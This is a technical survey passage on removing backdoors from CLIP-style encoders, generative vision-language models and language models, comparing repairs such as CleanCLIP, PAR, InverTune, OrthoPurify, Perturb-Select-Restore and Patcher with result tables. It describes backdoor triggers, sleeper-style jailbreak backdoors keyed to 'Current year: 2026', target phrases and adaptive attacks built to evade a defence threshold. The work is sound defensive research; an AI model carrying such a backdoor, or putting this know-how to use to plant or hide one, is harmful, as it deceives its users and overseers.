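The drop in clean accuracy from the backdoored model to the repaired one measures the loss from the repair alone. A defender who has no clean copy of the model can make only this comparison. The drop from the original model to the repaired one measures the combined loss from the attack and the repair. The repaired model's own clean accuracy is the baseline only for its accuracy on triggered inputs.

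A repair can appear to improve a model when its clean accuracy is compared only with that of the backdoored model. In *InverTune*, a BadEncoder attack left a ResNet-50 version of CLIP with 53.10% clean accuracy, and the repair raised it by 2.74 points to 55.84%. The clean model scored 59.69%, so the repaired model was still 3.85 points below it.

Mudjacking's accuracy figures come from downstream classifiers built on the repaired encoder, so its loss of about one point on a ten-class task isn't comparable to a loss in zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 classes.

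### Further training on clean data

CleanCLIP adds a second task to CLIP's ordinary training. Its loss is

L = L_CLIP + λ L_self

where L_CLIP is the ordinary training loss. L_self asks the image encoder to match each image with an altered copy of itself, and the text encoder to match each caption with an edited copy. A poisoned model has learned to connect the trigger with the attacker's captions. The extra task makes each encoder learn from its own kind of data, independently of the other, which should weaken that connection.

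CleanCLIP's extra task helps remove the backdoor. On ViT-L/14 with BadNets, the attack still worked on 58.04% of triggered images after plain fine-tuning, but on only 1.38% after CleanCLIP.

The reason accuracy falls so much is less clear. In the ViT-B/32 test, the main cause was probably the further training itself, which used a set of captions far smaller and less varied than the 400 million CLIP had learned from. Plain fine-tuning, which has no L_self, lost nearly as much accuracy as CleanCLIP. Another possible cause, as Singh and colleagues point out, is that strong alterations can make a caption false. If an image is mirrored, for example, "a dog to the left of a car" no longer describes it.

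The clean accuracy lost without triggered examples also depends on the set-up. When Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on a ViT-B/32 model with a BadNets backdoor, using 250,000 clean pairs, clean accuracy fell 4.5 points, from 59.6% to 55.1%. This was less than half the loss that Abdelraheem and colleagues measured with the same encoder and type of attack. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective* reports that the way the model was originally trained matters too.

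At intervals during training, RoCLIP replaces an image's caption with the most similar one from a pool of other captions. A triggered image is then not always paired with the attacker's text, so the model is less likely to learn to link the trigger to that text. This suits RoCLIP's original purpose, training a model from scratch on poisoned data. When a model needs repair, it has already learned the link, and the clean data contain no poisoned pairs to break up.

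### Triggers that survive the alterations

Some of CleanCLIP's alterations resemble noise, and the usual BadNets and Blended triggers in CLIP experiments are random noise. Singh and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained part of CleanCLIP's success, so they replaced the noise in the triggers with more regular patterns, such as coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in red.

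CleanCLIP did much worse against most of these. For the striped patch, increasing the weight λ lowered clean accuracy but hardly changed the attack success rate. Adding stripes to the set of alterations let CleanCLIP remove a Blended backdoor made of stripes, but it still failed against the text. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know which alterations to add.

Their own method, PAR (Perturb and Recover), doesn't depend on the alterations resembling the trigger. It pushes the whole model away from its backdoored state while training it to match clean images with their captions. For a batch of n clean images v, the distance moved by the image encoder is

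S_image = (1/n) Σ ‖f′(v) − f(v)‖²

where f is the backdoored encoder, f′ is the encoder under repair, and all vectors have length 1. S_text is the same quantity for the captions. The full loss is

L = L_CLIP − ½ (S_image + S_text)

and either distance drops out of the formula once it exceeds a threshold τ. From then on, training mostly restores the match between images and captions.

Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15. Since the squared distance is 2 − 2 sim, this corresponds to an average similarity of about −0.08, so the new vectors are roughly at right angles to the old ones. A downstream classifier trained on the old vectors would almost certainly need retraining after PAR. Mudjacking's locality loss instead keeps clean vectors near their old positions.

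Moving the vectors does not by itself guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If both encoders rotated all their vectors in the same way, every vector would move, but the similarity between a triggered picture and the word "banana" would stay the same. Training does not seem to produce this shared rotation, since the attack success rate falls in every test, though sometimes not by enough.

The table gives results for ResNet-50, again as clean accuracy and then attack success rate.

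| Trigger | No repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, noise patch | 57.5% / 99.2% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| BadNets, striped patch | 57.6% / 99.8% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
| Blended, noise | 57.7% / 99.4% | 53.4% / 19.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% |
| Blended, stripes | 57.6% / 95.6% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Blended, text | 56.9% / 95.6% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |
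| BadCLIP | 58.6% / 98.8% | 53.8% / 40.1% | 53.4% / 30.4% |

The two methods have almost the same clean accuracy because Singh and colleagues chose τ to match CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch. The methods are therefore better compared by attack success rate, which is lower for PAR in every row. But PAR loses about four or five points of clean accuracy, and the striped patch still triggers the backdoor on 42.4% of images.

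A defender can lower that figure by raising τ, but this also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Changing the data had a similar effect. On ViT-B/32, after PAR with 250,000 real pairs, the striped patch still worked on 50.1% of images, and clean accuracy was 54.4%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, whose images came from a text-to-image model, the attack success rate was 3.7%, but clean accuracy was only 48.0%, down from 59.8% before the repair. The paper calls the drop slight, which understates a loss of nearly twelve points. The synthetic pairs did not reduce the model's ability to find the right caption for a picture, so the damage may be limited to some uses.

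### Estimating the trigger from the model

A defender without a flagged image can use trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. DECREE, a method for detecting backdoored encoders, looks for the smallest patch or overlay that makes the encoder produce similar vectors for very different images. It needs clean images but no labels, and it does not change the model's weights.

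A small pattern is suspicious because a clean encoder usually needs a large one. On ViT-B/32, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the pattern size was 14.74% of the maximum for the clean model, 2.12% for BadNets and 4.45% for Blended. WaNet was closer to the clean model, at 9.23%.

To repair the model, they added DECREE's pattern to clean images and checked which ImageNet class the backdoored model assigned to them. They used that class as the target to build a set of triggered examples, then ran TBAR as usual. Only the source of the trigger changes, not the method or the model, so this is the most direct measure of how much having the real trigger helps.

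| Model and attack | TBAR with the real trigger | TBAR with DECREE's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 59.28% / 0.38% | 60.29% / 0.33% |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 60.46% / 0.09% | 55.56% / 0.90% |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 60.14% / 0.05% | 56.85% / 0.64% |
| ViT-L/14, BadNets | 74.16% / 0.14% | 74.26% / 15.28% |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.25% / 0.19% | 73.68% / 1.20% |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.08% / 0.19% | 74.42% / 0.00% |

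On ViT-B/32, removing the backdoor with the real trigger loses less clean accuracy than removing it with an estimated trigger, by 4.9 points for Blended and 3.3 for WaNet. For BadNets, the estimated trigger does slightly better.

On the larger model, by contrast, clean accuracy hardly depends on the source of the trigger, but using the estimated trigger leaves the BadNets attack working on 15.28% of images. CleanCLIP reduced this figure to 1.38% on the same model but lost 5.9 points of clean accuracy.

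The stopping rule may explain the leftover backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues increased α until the estimated trigger stopped working, and then typically for ten more steps. They stopped sooner if clean accuracy fell below a set share of its earlier value. For ViT-L/14 that share was 98%, which put the limit at 73.4%. The repaired model scored 74.26%, so the search probably ended because the estimated trigger no longer worked, even though the attacker's trigger still did.

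DECREE fails to detect the BadCLIP backdoor, so there is no result to compare for that attack. A defender who relied on DECREE would have no trigger to subtract.

DECREE can also lead to the wrong target. In a test with SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the whole picture, the backdoored model classified images with DECREE's pattern as "television". The clean CLIP did the same, so the label came from an existing quirk of CLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the true target, "banana", by looking for the class whose scores differed most between the clean and backdoored models. That works in an experiment, but a defender with a clean copy could use that instead of repairing the backdoored model.

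### Finding the target class first

*InverTune* (2026) finds the attacker's target class before it looks for the trigger. It first computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single alteration that makes a model misclassify almost any picture. A backdoored model is often easiest to push toward the target class, so that class should become much more common among the predictions when the perturbation is applied.

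With BadCLIP and the target "mushroom", the number of ImageNet test images classified as mushrooms rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The signal was weaker for other attacks. With WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.38 percentage points and "agaric", another kind of mushroom, by 25.99.

The method next reconstructs a trigger for that class. It adjusts a pattern, and a mask that sets where the pattern covers the picture, until the altered pictures match the target's text. Other terms in the loss keep the mask small and the pictures close to the originals. For BadCLIP, the reconstructed trigger fooled the model on 89.72% of images, compared with 98.36% for the real trigger.

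The repair then changes only the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers whose average activity changes unusually strongly and uses K-means to separate the most affected neurons from the rest. It trains these for 200 steps on a loss with two parts:

L = Σ (a_clean − a_triggered)² + β (s_new − s_old)²

Here a is a neuron's activity, with and without the trigger, and s is the similarity between a clean image and its text, before and after the repair. As in Mudjacking, one part removes the trigger's effect and the other preserves behaviour on clean images.

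The experiments used ResNet-50 and compared several repairs on the same backdoored models.

| Attack | No repair | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.21% / 87.73% | 51.92% / 4.62% | 53.57% / 6.03% | 56.12% / 0.02% |
| Blended | 58.74% / 96.35% | 51.38% / 52.36% | 54.18% / 0.16% | 53.50% / 0.14% |
| SIG | 58.30% / 82.57% | 51.42% / 36.72% | 51.96% / 22.94% | 54.27% / 0.28% |
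| WaNet | 58.64% / 96.18% | 51.45% / 24.98% | 53.89% / 4.51% | 54.76% / 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 53.10% / 80.13% | 55.29% / 5.21% | 54.25% / 2.27% | 55.84% / 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 58.32% / 98.36% | 54.18% / 75.17% | 50.95% / 17.78% | 55.25% / 0.49% |

*InverTune* nearly removes all six backdoors, including BadCLIP, without using any triggered examples. Clean accuracy rises for BadEncoder and falls by 2.1 to 5.2 points for the others. The abstract reports a loss of 3.07 points and an average reduction in attack success of 97.87 points, but both figures match only the BadCLIP results.

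InverTune had a data advantage over its rivals because it used 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set and was tested on ImageNet, while the others trained on 500,000 captioned images from a different source. A separate test of matching captions to photographs suggests that this doesn't fully explain the difference in results. For the BadCLIP model, InverTune lowered the share of pictures with a correct caption among the top ten from 71.32% to 69.58%, while PAR lowered it to 65.73%.

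The repair depends heavily on the quality of the estimated trigger. When the experimenters used the universal perturbation instead of reconstructing the trigger, BadCLIP still succeeded on 54.33% of images after the repair. The repair still worked when the assumed target class was wrong but close to the true one. Assuming "agaric" left a success rate of only 0.97%, while assuming "bee" left 78.88%. A flagged image would help identify the target class even before anyone recovers its trigger, because the classifier's wrong answer is usually the target.

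Repair lowers clean accuracy more when a model has several backdoors. In a model with four, three still worked on more than 20% of triggered images after one round of repair. A second round cut the success rate of all four to 2.34% or less, but by then clean accuracy had fallen from 58.40% to 54.81%.

These results can't be ranked against those from the other papers. Singh and colleagues found that PAR reduced BadCLIP's success rate on ViT-B/32 to 18.2%, but in the *InverTune* experiments PAR left it at 76.37% on the same type of encoder. The two sets of experiments used different target classes and amounts of clean data, and the InverTune team changed PAR's learning rate because the original settings did not perform as reported on their larger dataset. Since results for one method can differ by nearly 60 points, differences of two or three points between papers are meaningless.

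### Repairs that leave the encoders frozen

Some CLIP users adapt the model without retraining its encoders. They use prompt tuning, which trains a small set of vectors to replace a written prompt such as "A photo of a". An attacker who controls this training can hide a backdoor in the small network that generates the vectors.

*CLIP-Inspector* looks for backdoors of this kind. For each candidate class, it searches for an overlay that changes no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range but makes 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled pictures look like that class to the model. The search maximises the gap between the candidate's score and the highest score of any other class. If one class is far easier to reach than the rest, the method flags the model and takes that class as the target.

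It was right about 47 of 50 models. The search covered at most 50 candidate classes, always including the true target, which makes the task easier than it would be for a defender with no idea of the target.

The defender repairs the model by adding the reconstructed overlay to clean pictures and fine-tuning on them with their true labels. On average, the attack success rate fell from 84.37% to 6.10% and clean accuracy rose from 80.61% to 80.82%. The rise came almost entirely from one attack, SIBA, where clean accuracy rose by two points. For the other attacks, clean accuracy stayed level or fell by up to 0.6 points.

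Little clean accuracy is lost because the encoders stay frozen and the defender has labelled pictures from the task on which accuracy is measured. Neither condition holds for a provider who has to repair an encoder for many unknown tasks. The BadCLIP attack in these tests is the one by Bai and colleagues, which leaves the encoders clean, so the tests provide no evidence about the optimised patch that DECREE misses.

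Prompt tuning can also suppress a backdoor in the encoder. Class-wise prompt tuning constructs a stand-in for the trigger, then learns a separate text prompt for each class so that the model no longer assigns triggered pictures to the target class. Across seven attacks, clean accuracy averaged 58.86% and the attack success rate averaged 0.39%.

Repulsive visual prompt tuning needs no triggered images. It adds learned vectors to the image encoder's input and trains them on a few labelled images per class. The training pushes the encoder's internal features away from their original values while still rewarding correct answers, so that only features useful for the task remain. The method tunes 0.27% as many parameters as CLIP contains, and it lowered the success rate of a strong attack on ImageNet from 89.70% to 2.76%.

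Neither method strictly repairs the model, because the backdoored weights remain. Anyone who uses the encoder without the new prompts still gets the backdoor. New text prompts don't help a client who receives only image vectors from a cloud service, and visual prompts trained for one task may not suit another.

### Setting the strength of a repair without the trigger

Nearly all of these methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy against the remaining backdoor, so the reported loss of clean accuracy depends partly on the value chosen. With *InverTune* and BadCLIP, this setting is the weight β.

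| β | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54.29% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 55.25% | 0.49% |
| 1.0 | 56.38% | 5.86% |
| 1.75 | 57.00% | 10.65% |

The experimenters could choose 0.5 because they had the real trigger and could measure the right-hand column. A defender without a triggered example can measure only the middle column and so would choose 1.75, which leaves the attack working on one image in ten. Measuring with an estimated trigger is better than having no trigger at all, but it seems to have ended the repair too early for BadNets on ViT-L/14.

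A flagged image can help the defender test a repair even if the repair doesn't use it. If the trigger is a patch, the defender can paste the recovered pixels onto clean pictures and measure the attack success rate at each setting.

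## Repairing models that generate text

The repairs described so far apply to models that output a label or a feature vector. Generative vision-language models such as LLaVA generate text instead, which changes what a backdoor can do, how researchers measure it and which weights need repair. Two methods from autumn 2026, OrthoPurify and Perturb-Select-Restore, repair these models without any triggered example. A third, Patcher, starts from a single reported failure, as Mudjacking does, but works only on text.

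### Wrong answers without a fixed set of labels

An attacker has far more wrong outputs to choose from when a model generates text, because it can produce any sentence, whereas a ten-class classifier can mislabel an image in only nine ways. *ProjLens* (2026) describes four backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, each with a different kind of wrong output.

| Output on a triggered image | Trigger | Attack success rate |
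|---|---|---|
| A refusal to answer | Noise over the whole image | 91.80% |
| A normal caption with an added phrase | Coloured patch in a fixed place | 98.30% |
| The caption of a different picture | Icon at a random place | 97.00% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | Oil-painting style | 82.00% |

The added phrase can also appear in answers to questions about a picture. In examples from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the rest of the answer stays close to what the model would normally write.

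To measure attack success, researchers usually pick a target phrase and count how many of the model's answers to triggered images contain it. The tests of OrthoPurify and Perturb-Select-Restore both use "you have been hacked lol". This is easy to automate, but it doesn't measure anything else about the answer. If a repaired model described a triggered photograph of a motorcycle as a bowl of soup without using the phrase, the attack would count as defeated.

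Neither of the two autumn papers scores repaired models' answers to triggered images, so neither reports an equivalent of accuracy on triggered inputs. The OrthoPurify paper does show a few examples, in which the repaired model describes the motorcycle correctly.

### Measuring clean performance in written answers

Clean accuracy also needs a substitute, because two good captions of the same picture can use different words. CIDEr, the usual score for captions, compares a caption's word sequences with those in captions people wrote for the same picture, and gives rarer sequences more weight. Papers typically multiply the score by 100, and good models can then score above 100.

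A caption's CIDEr score depends on its style as well as its correctness. Qwen3-VL tends to write long captions, which match the short human ones poorly. It scores about 70 in the OrthoPurify experiments and about 128 in the Perturb-Select-Restore experiments, though both use photographs from COCO. A change of a few points after a repair may therefore mean only that the captions have become longer or shorter.

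VQAv2 is the standard benchmark for questions about pictures, with ten human answers per question. A model's answer gets full credit if at least three people gave the same answer. Most of these answers are one to three words long, so the score is a poor measure of longer explanations.

Multiple-choice and yes/no tests reveal even less, because the model only has to rank the right option above the others, and it can keep doing so while its written answers get worse. *ProjLens* gives an example from the attacker's side. After the refusal backdoor was planted, the score on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture, rose slightly from 80.2% to 80.9%. Over the same training, the probability the model gave to a refusal on clean images rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, although it still answered those images normally.

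In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) measured such shifts directly in text-only models by comparing next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts before and after a repair. They also found that the direction of a backdoor in a model's internal activity overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing the backdoor alone made the model comply with more of those requests, a change that a test of general knowledge would not detect.

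A repaired vision-language model could also rely more on the wording of a question and less on the picture. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) is about ordinary mistakes, not backdoors, but its tests would be useful here too. One replaces the picture with a black image to measure how many questions the model can answer correctly without the picture.

### Backdoors in the projector

LLaVA connects its image encoder to its language model with a small network called the projector (or adapter). Developers often adapt a model to a new task by training only the projector, because it is much smaller than the other two parts. If their training data is poisoned, the backdoor ends up in the projector. All four backdoors in the *ProjLens* table came from training the projector alone.

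Repairing the encoder, as Mudjacking does, would not help in that case, because the encoder was never trained to treat the trigger differently from other inputs. TBAR's subtraction could in principle be applied to a projector's weights, but Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it only on encoders.

The original projector, from before the poisoned training, is often public, so a defender facing a projector backdoor can see exactly how the weights have changed. Restoring the original would remove the backdoor, but also everything the model had learned about its task. In one test with Qwen3-VL, this lowered the CIDEr score from above 120 to 68.84. OrthoPurify and Perturb-Select-Restore are designed to undo only the harmful part of the training.

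### OrthoPurify

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned training with those from clean training on the same task. The two were similar in size and mostly in direction. But for each of six attacks, at least one of the main directions in the poisoned change was nearly at right angles to every direction in the clean change. They call these directions hijacked because poisoned training used them for the backdoor instead of the task.

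To find these directions, a defender needs a clean model to compare with. OrthoPurify builds a rough one from the original projector and 64 clean examples. For each weight matrix in the projector, the steps are:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones: ΔW = W_suspect − W_original.
2. Train a fresh copy of the original projector on the clean examples for eight steps, and compute its weight change in the same way.
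3. Apply singular value decomposition to both changes. This splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. Keep the top ten from each, as the columns of V_suspect and V_clean.
4. Compute the principal angles between the two sets, which measure how far each direction in one is from its best match in the other. They come from a second decomposition, V_suspectᵀ V_clean = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) Qᵀ.
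5. Treat every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked, and collect these directions as the columns of a matrix D.
6. Remove them from the weight change: W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ.

The last formula partly resets the layer. If d is one of the hijacked directions, then W_repaired d = W_original d, so the layer responds to input along d as it did before the poisoned training. The repair does not change the layer's response to input perpendicular to all the hijacked directions.

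For example, suppose OrthoPurify compares only the top two directions in a layer with three inputs. The poisoned training mainly changed the weights on inputs 1 and 2, and the clean training mainly changed those on inputs 1 and 3. Input 1 appears in both, so its angle is 0°. Input 2 is at 90° to both clean directions, so OrthoPurify restores the original weights on input 2 and keeps the new weights on input 1.

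Eight training steps are far too few to produce a good model, but the main directions settle early. After two steps, the hijacked directions found with the rough model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Besides BadNets, Blended and WaNet, they used ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image, and two attacks designed for generative models, TrojVLM and VLOOD. In all 24 combinations of model, task and attack, the attack success rate was between 81.64% and 100% before the repair and 0% after it. Each test used 512 images, so a true rate of up to about 0.6% is compatible with these results. The table gives the clean scores before and after the repair.

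| Attack | LLaVA, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 121.48 → 125.85 | 70.92 → 71.59 | 76.92 → 77.47 | 84.24 → 79.95 |
| Blended | 129.98 → 131.79 | 67.86 → 69.95 | 67.84 → 65.49 | 83.56 → 86.00 |
| WaNet | 121.48 → 126.20 | 68.04 → 69.79 | 76.14 → 79.69 | 84.86 → 84.57 |
| ISSBA | 126.74 → 125.12 | 66.01 → 64.94 | 66.41 → 66.80 | 83.07 → 84.77 |
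| TrojVLM | 107.66 → 130.08 | 79.20 → 74.06 | 75.42 → 76.69 | 83.72 → 81.25 |
| VLOOD | 117.36 → 121.84 | 24.97 → 25.03 | 70.18 → 61.39 | 85.29 → 84.57 |

The score rises in 15 cases and falls in nine. The largest loss is 8.8 points, for VLOOD on LLaVA's question answering. The gains can't all be credited to removing the backdoor, because the method also raised the caption score of an unpoisoned LLaVA from 125.23 to 133.07. It lowered an unpoisoned LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.03 to 66.93. The paper recommends the method as a routine precaution and calls its effect on clean models negligible, which is hard to reconcile with this four-point loss.

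A control experiment supports the idea that specific directions carry the backdoor. For BadNets on LLaVA, OrthoPurify removed three directions that made up only 3.4% of the weight change (measured by squared size). Removing three random directions from the top ten left the attack success rate at 70.7% on average, with wide variation between draws. Removing the three that best matched clean training left the rate at 83.79% and lowered the caption score by about nine points.

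However, the attack rarely succeeded when the experimenters kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the weight change. The backdoor in these models therefore depends partly on weights that also serve the task, so the two are less independent than TBAR's account suggests.

The clean examples should resemble the model's task. OrthoPurify still removed the BadNets backdoor from LLaVA when the examples came from another photograph collection, but the caption score fell from 121.48 to 111.80, whereas it rose to 125.85 with examples that matched the task.

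The 50° threshold can also fail against an attacker who knows about it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained BadNets backdoors with a penalty for straying from the clean directions. Repair at 50° left attack success rates of 91% to 96% unless the penalty was strong enough to ruin the backdoor. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the rate back to zero, with little loss in caption scores. But a defender without a triggered image would not know that the 50° default had failed.

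The method also works to some extent on backdoors outside the projector. When the backdoor was only in LLaVA's image encoder, the method reduced the attack success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% for a clean model.

### Perturb-Select-Restore

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, also reset part of the projector but choose it differently. They noticed that small, deliberately harmful changes to a projector's weights raised the error on clean images more if the projector had a backdoor. Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), looks for the output channels most sensitive to such changes. A channel is one of the numbers a layer outputs, together with the row of weights and the bias that produce it.

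PSR gives each channel a score θ, which starts at 1, and a temporary disturbance δ of at most 1.6%. The channel's output u becomes

u θ (1 + δ)

The procedure then uses 256 clean examples and leaves the model's own weights alone until the last step:

1. Adjust the disturbances over two steps to make the model's clean answers as bad as possible.
2. Hold the disturbances fixed and adjust the scores by one step to lower L(θ, δ) + 0.5 L(θ, 0) + 0.006 Σθ, where L is the model's ordinary loss on the clean examples.
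3. Repeat both steps for 1,000 rounds.
4. In each layer, take the 30% of channels with the lowest scores and restore their original weights and biases.

The first term of the formula lowers the score of channels that do a lot of damage when disturbed. The second protects channels that the model needs for normal answers, and the third lowers every score slightly so that no channel gets a high score by default.

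The experiments used the same two models, two tasks and six kinds of attack as those for OrthoPurify. As a control, Liu, Zhang and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen channels. Each range in the table covers all six attacks.

| Model and task | Attack success rate, no repair | Random channels restored | PSR | Change in clean score with PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 92.4–99.4% | 0.7–34.1% | 0.0–1.6% | −3.5 to +3.3 |
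| Qwen3-VL, captions | 91.3–99.3% | 16.4–67.8% | 0.0–1.7% | −4.7 to +4.4 |
| LLaVA, questions | 94.2–99.9% | 0.2–53.0% | 0.1–1.4% | −15.0 to +1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 90.6–96.3% | 4.0–13.1% | 0.0–0.6% | −1.3 to +4.7 |

PSR nearly removes every backdoor, but the control, which restores randomly chosen channels, does surprisingly well. For BadNets on LLaVA's captions, the control lowered the attack success rate from 99.38% to 0.66%, slightly better than PSR's 0.84%. Much of the benefit on LLaVA seems to come from resetting almost a third of the projector, regardless of which channels are chosen. The choice matters more for Qwen3-VL's captions, where some attacks still worked on more than half of triggered images after random channels were restored.

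The 15-point loss occurred on question answering with LLaVA after the VLOOD attack. The attack had already damaged this model, which answered only 41.60% of clean questions correctly, and PSR lowered that to 26.57%. OrthoPurify's worst result was with the same attack, model and task.

Restoring more channels removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the model learned. Copying the original values is much better than setting the chosen channels to zero, which lowered Qwen3-VL's caption scores from 123–126 to 97–118.

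We cannot tell which of the two methods is better, because the two papers' results differ widely even for plain fine-tuning on clean data. Against the Blended attack on LLaVA's captions, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 93.16% in the OrthoPurify experiments and 0.00% in the PSR experiments, although both used the same target phrase and trained for two passes. The papers also share two authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

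Both methods need the original projector and assume that it is clean. If an attacker poisoned it before its release, restoring its weights could restore the backdoor. Neither method uses a flagged image, which is convenient for checking a downloaded model before use, but a defender who has caught a triggered image can use it only to test the repaired model.

### Patcher and the single reported failure

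Patcher, published in June 2026, starts from the same kind of evidence as Mudjacking. A user reports one prompt and the bad response it produced, and the defender has the model's weights but not its training data. Gao and colleagues designed Patcher for language models with a jailbreak backdoor, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. In most of their tests, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2026".

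The first stage finds the trigger. Patcher computes how unlikely the model finds the reported response r, given the prompt x:

L(x, r) = −Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | x, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

where rⱼ is the j-th token of the response. It then takes the gradient of this number with respect to each prompt token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model). The length of the gradient is the token's score. A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect how likely the bad response is, as one would expect of a trigger.

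Like Mudjacking, Patcher then uses K-means to pick out the high-scoring group as the recovered trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found 90% to 98% of the true trigger tokens, depending on the attack and task, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger. Unlike Mudjacking, it needs no correctly handled reference example, because it explains the bad response itself rather than a distance between two vectors.

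The second stage retrains the model on 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. Patcher inserts the recovered trigger into copies of the harmful prompts at random positions, since one report does not show where else the trigger might appear. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_refuse + L_KL-harm + L_KL-safe

The first part trains the model to refuse harmful prompts with and without the trigger. The other two limit how far its answers drift on harmful prompts without the trigger and on harmless prompts. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the old probabilities P for the next token with the new ones Q:

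D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v)), summed over all possible tokens v

It is zero when the two agree. These terms serve the same purpose as Mudjacking's locality loss, but they apply to the model's output instead of its feature vectors.

The repair needed both the triggered examples and the drift limits. Attacks still succeeded 88% to 96% of the time without the triggered examples. Without the drift limits, the attacks failed, but accuracy on SST2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, fell to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Limiting the change in the weights instead of the output caused the same drop in accuracy.

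Gao and colleagues compared Patcher with ten other methods. The table shows results for three of them, using Llama on SST2. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the accuracy. ROME and MEND are editing methods that change a single fact a model has learned, such as the capital of a country.

| Attack | No repair | Mudjacking | ROME | MEND | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% / 95% | 10% / 92% | 94% / 93% | 95% / 94% | 1% / 93% |
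| CBA (several trigger phrases) | 97% / 95% | 32% / 90% | 95% / 94% | 97% / 93% | 1% / 92% |
| UJB | 96% / 95% | 34% / 92% | 92% / 93% | 96% / 93% | 0% / 93% |
| Sleeper | 99% / 95% | 66% / 90% | 97% / 94% | 99% / 91% | 1% / 94% |
| POLISHED | 97% / 94% | 97% / 90% | 95% / 93% | 97% / 92% | 0% / 93% |

ROME and MEND barely affect the backdoors, which is unsurprising because they correct one statement at a time. Mudjacking does better but is unreliable, leaving attack success rates between 10% and 97%. Patcher reduces the rate to at most 1% here and at most 5% on the three other tasks tested with Llama.

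Mudjacking performs poorly partly because it struggles to find the trigger. When Gao and colleagues gave it the exact trigger, the attack success rate dropped from 97% to 29% for POLISHED and from 66% to 24% for Sleeper. But success rates across the five attacks still ranged from 10% to 32%, so its training objective is also poorly suited to these models.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Mudjacking. Gao and colleagues say their version of it makes triggered inputs less similar to the target class, whereas the original makes a triggered input more similar to a correctly handled one. A jailbreak backdoor also has no target class.

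In a second experiment, the trigger made the model produce a fixed phrase regardless of the request, which is closer to the attacks on captions. The attack still succeeded between 26% and 82% of the time after repair with Mudjacking, and again at most 1% of the time after repair with Patcher.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence of the quality of longer answers, since the model only had to choose between "positive" and "negative". Results on programming are more informative. In one experiment with a code-writing model, 62% of its programs passed their tests before the repair and 61% passed afterwards.

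### Adapting Patcher to images

No published method seems to repair a generative vision-language model from one flagged image, the question and the model's answer. Patcher is the closest, and several of its parts should also work for this task.

A defender could compute the score for parts of the image as well as for words, since the answer's probability depends on both. In Mudjacking's tests, gradients were worse than occlusion at finding a white square, so a defender might prefer to cover one region at a time and measure how much less likely the wrong answer becomes. This would not need a reference image or a correct answer.

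The defender should probably score only the suspicious part of the answer, because if the model inserts the attacker's phrase into a correct caption, the probability of the whole sentence also depends on the pixels that show the motorcycle. Clustering could still separate high scores from low ones, though scores for words and for image regions might be on different scales. The limits on drift would work unchanged with clean images and questions.

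Patcher's training target would have to change, because refusing is the right response to a harmful request but not to a request to describe a motorcycle. The defender would instead paste the trigger onto clean images and train the model to give the correct answer for each. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) does this for classifiers by adding a recovered trigger to clean inputs and keeping their true labels. For text models, Kim and colleagues describe an existing method that inserts a known trigger into ordinary prompts and keeps the clean responses.

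The trigger is the hardest part to transfer. Patcher can copy a phrase from one prompt into another without altering it. Among image triggers, only a patch can be copied this way, and ISSBA's pattern differs from one image to the next. When *LoRA as Oracle* recovers a large, diffuse pattern rather than a compact one, it discards the trigger and fine-tunes briefly on clean data.

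## Checking a repair and the triggers that survive it

A repair can correct the image a client reported, such as a misclassified cat, and still leave the backdoor working on many other pictures. The client will probably check the reported image first. After that, the defender should test fresh images with the recovered trigger, then variants of the trigger, clean accuracy on several tasks, and every way people use the model. The provider and the client have to share this work because only the client has the classifier.

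### The reported image and fresh images

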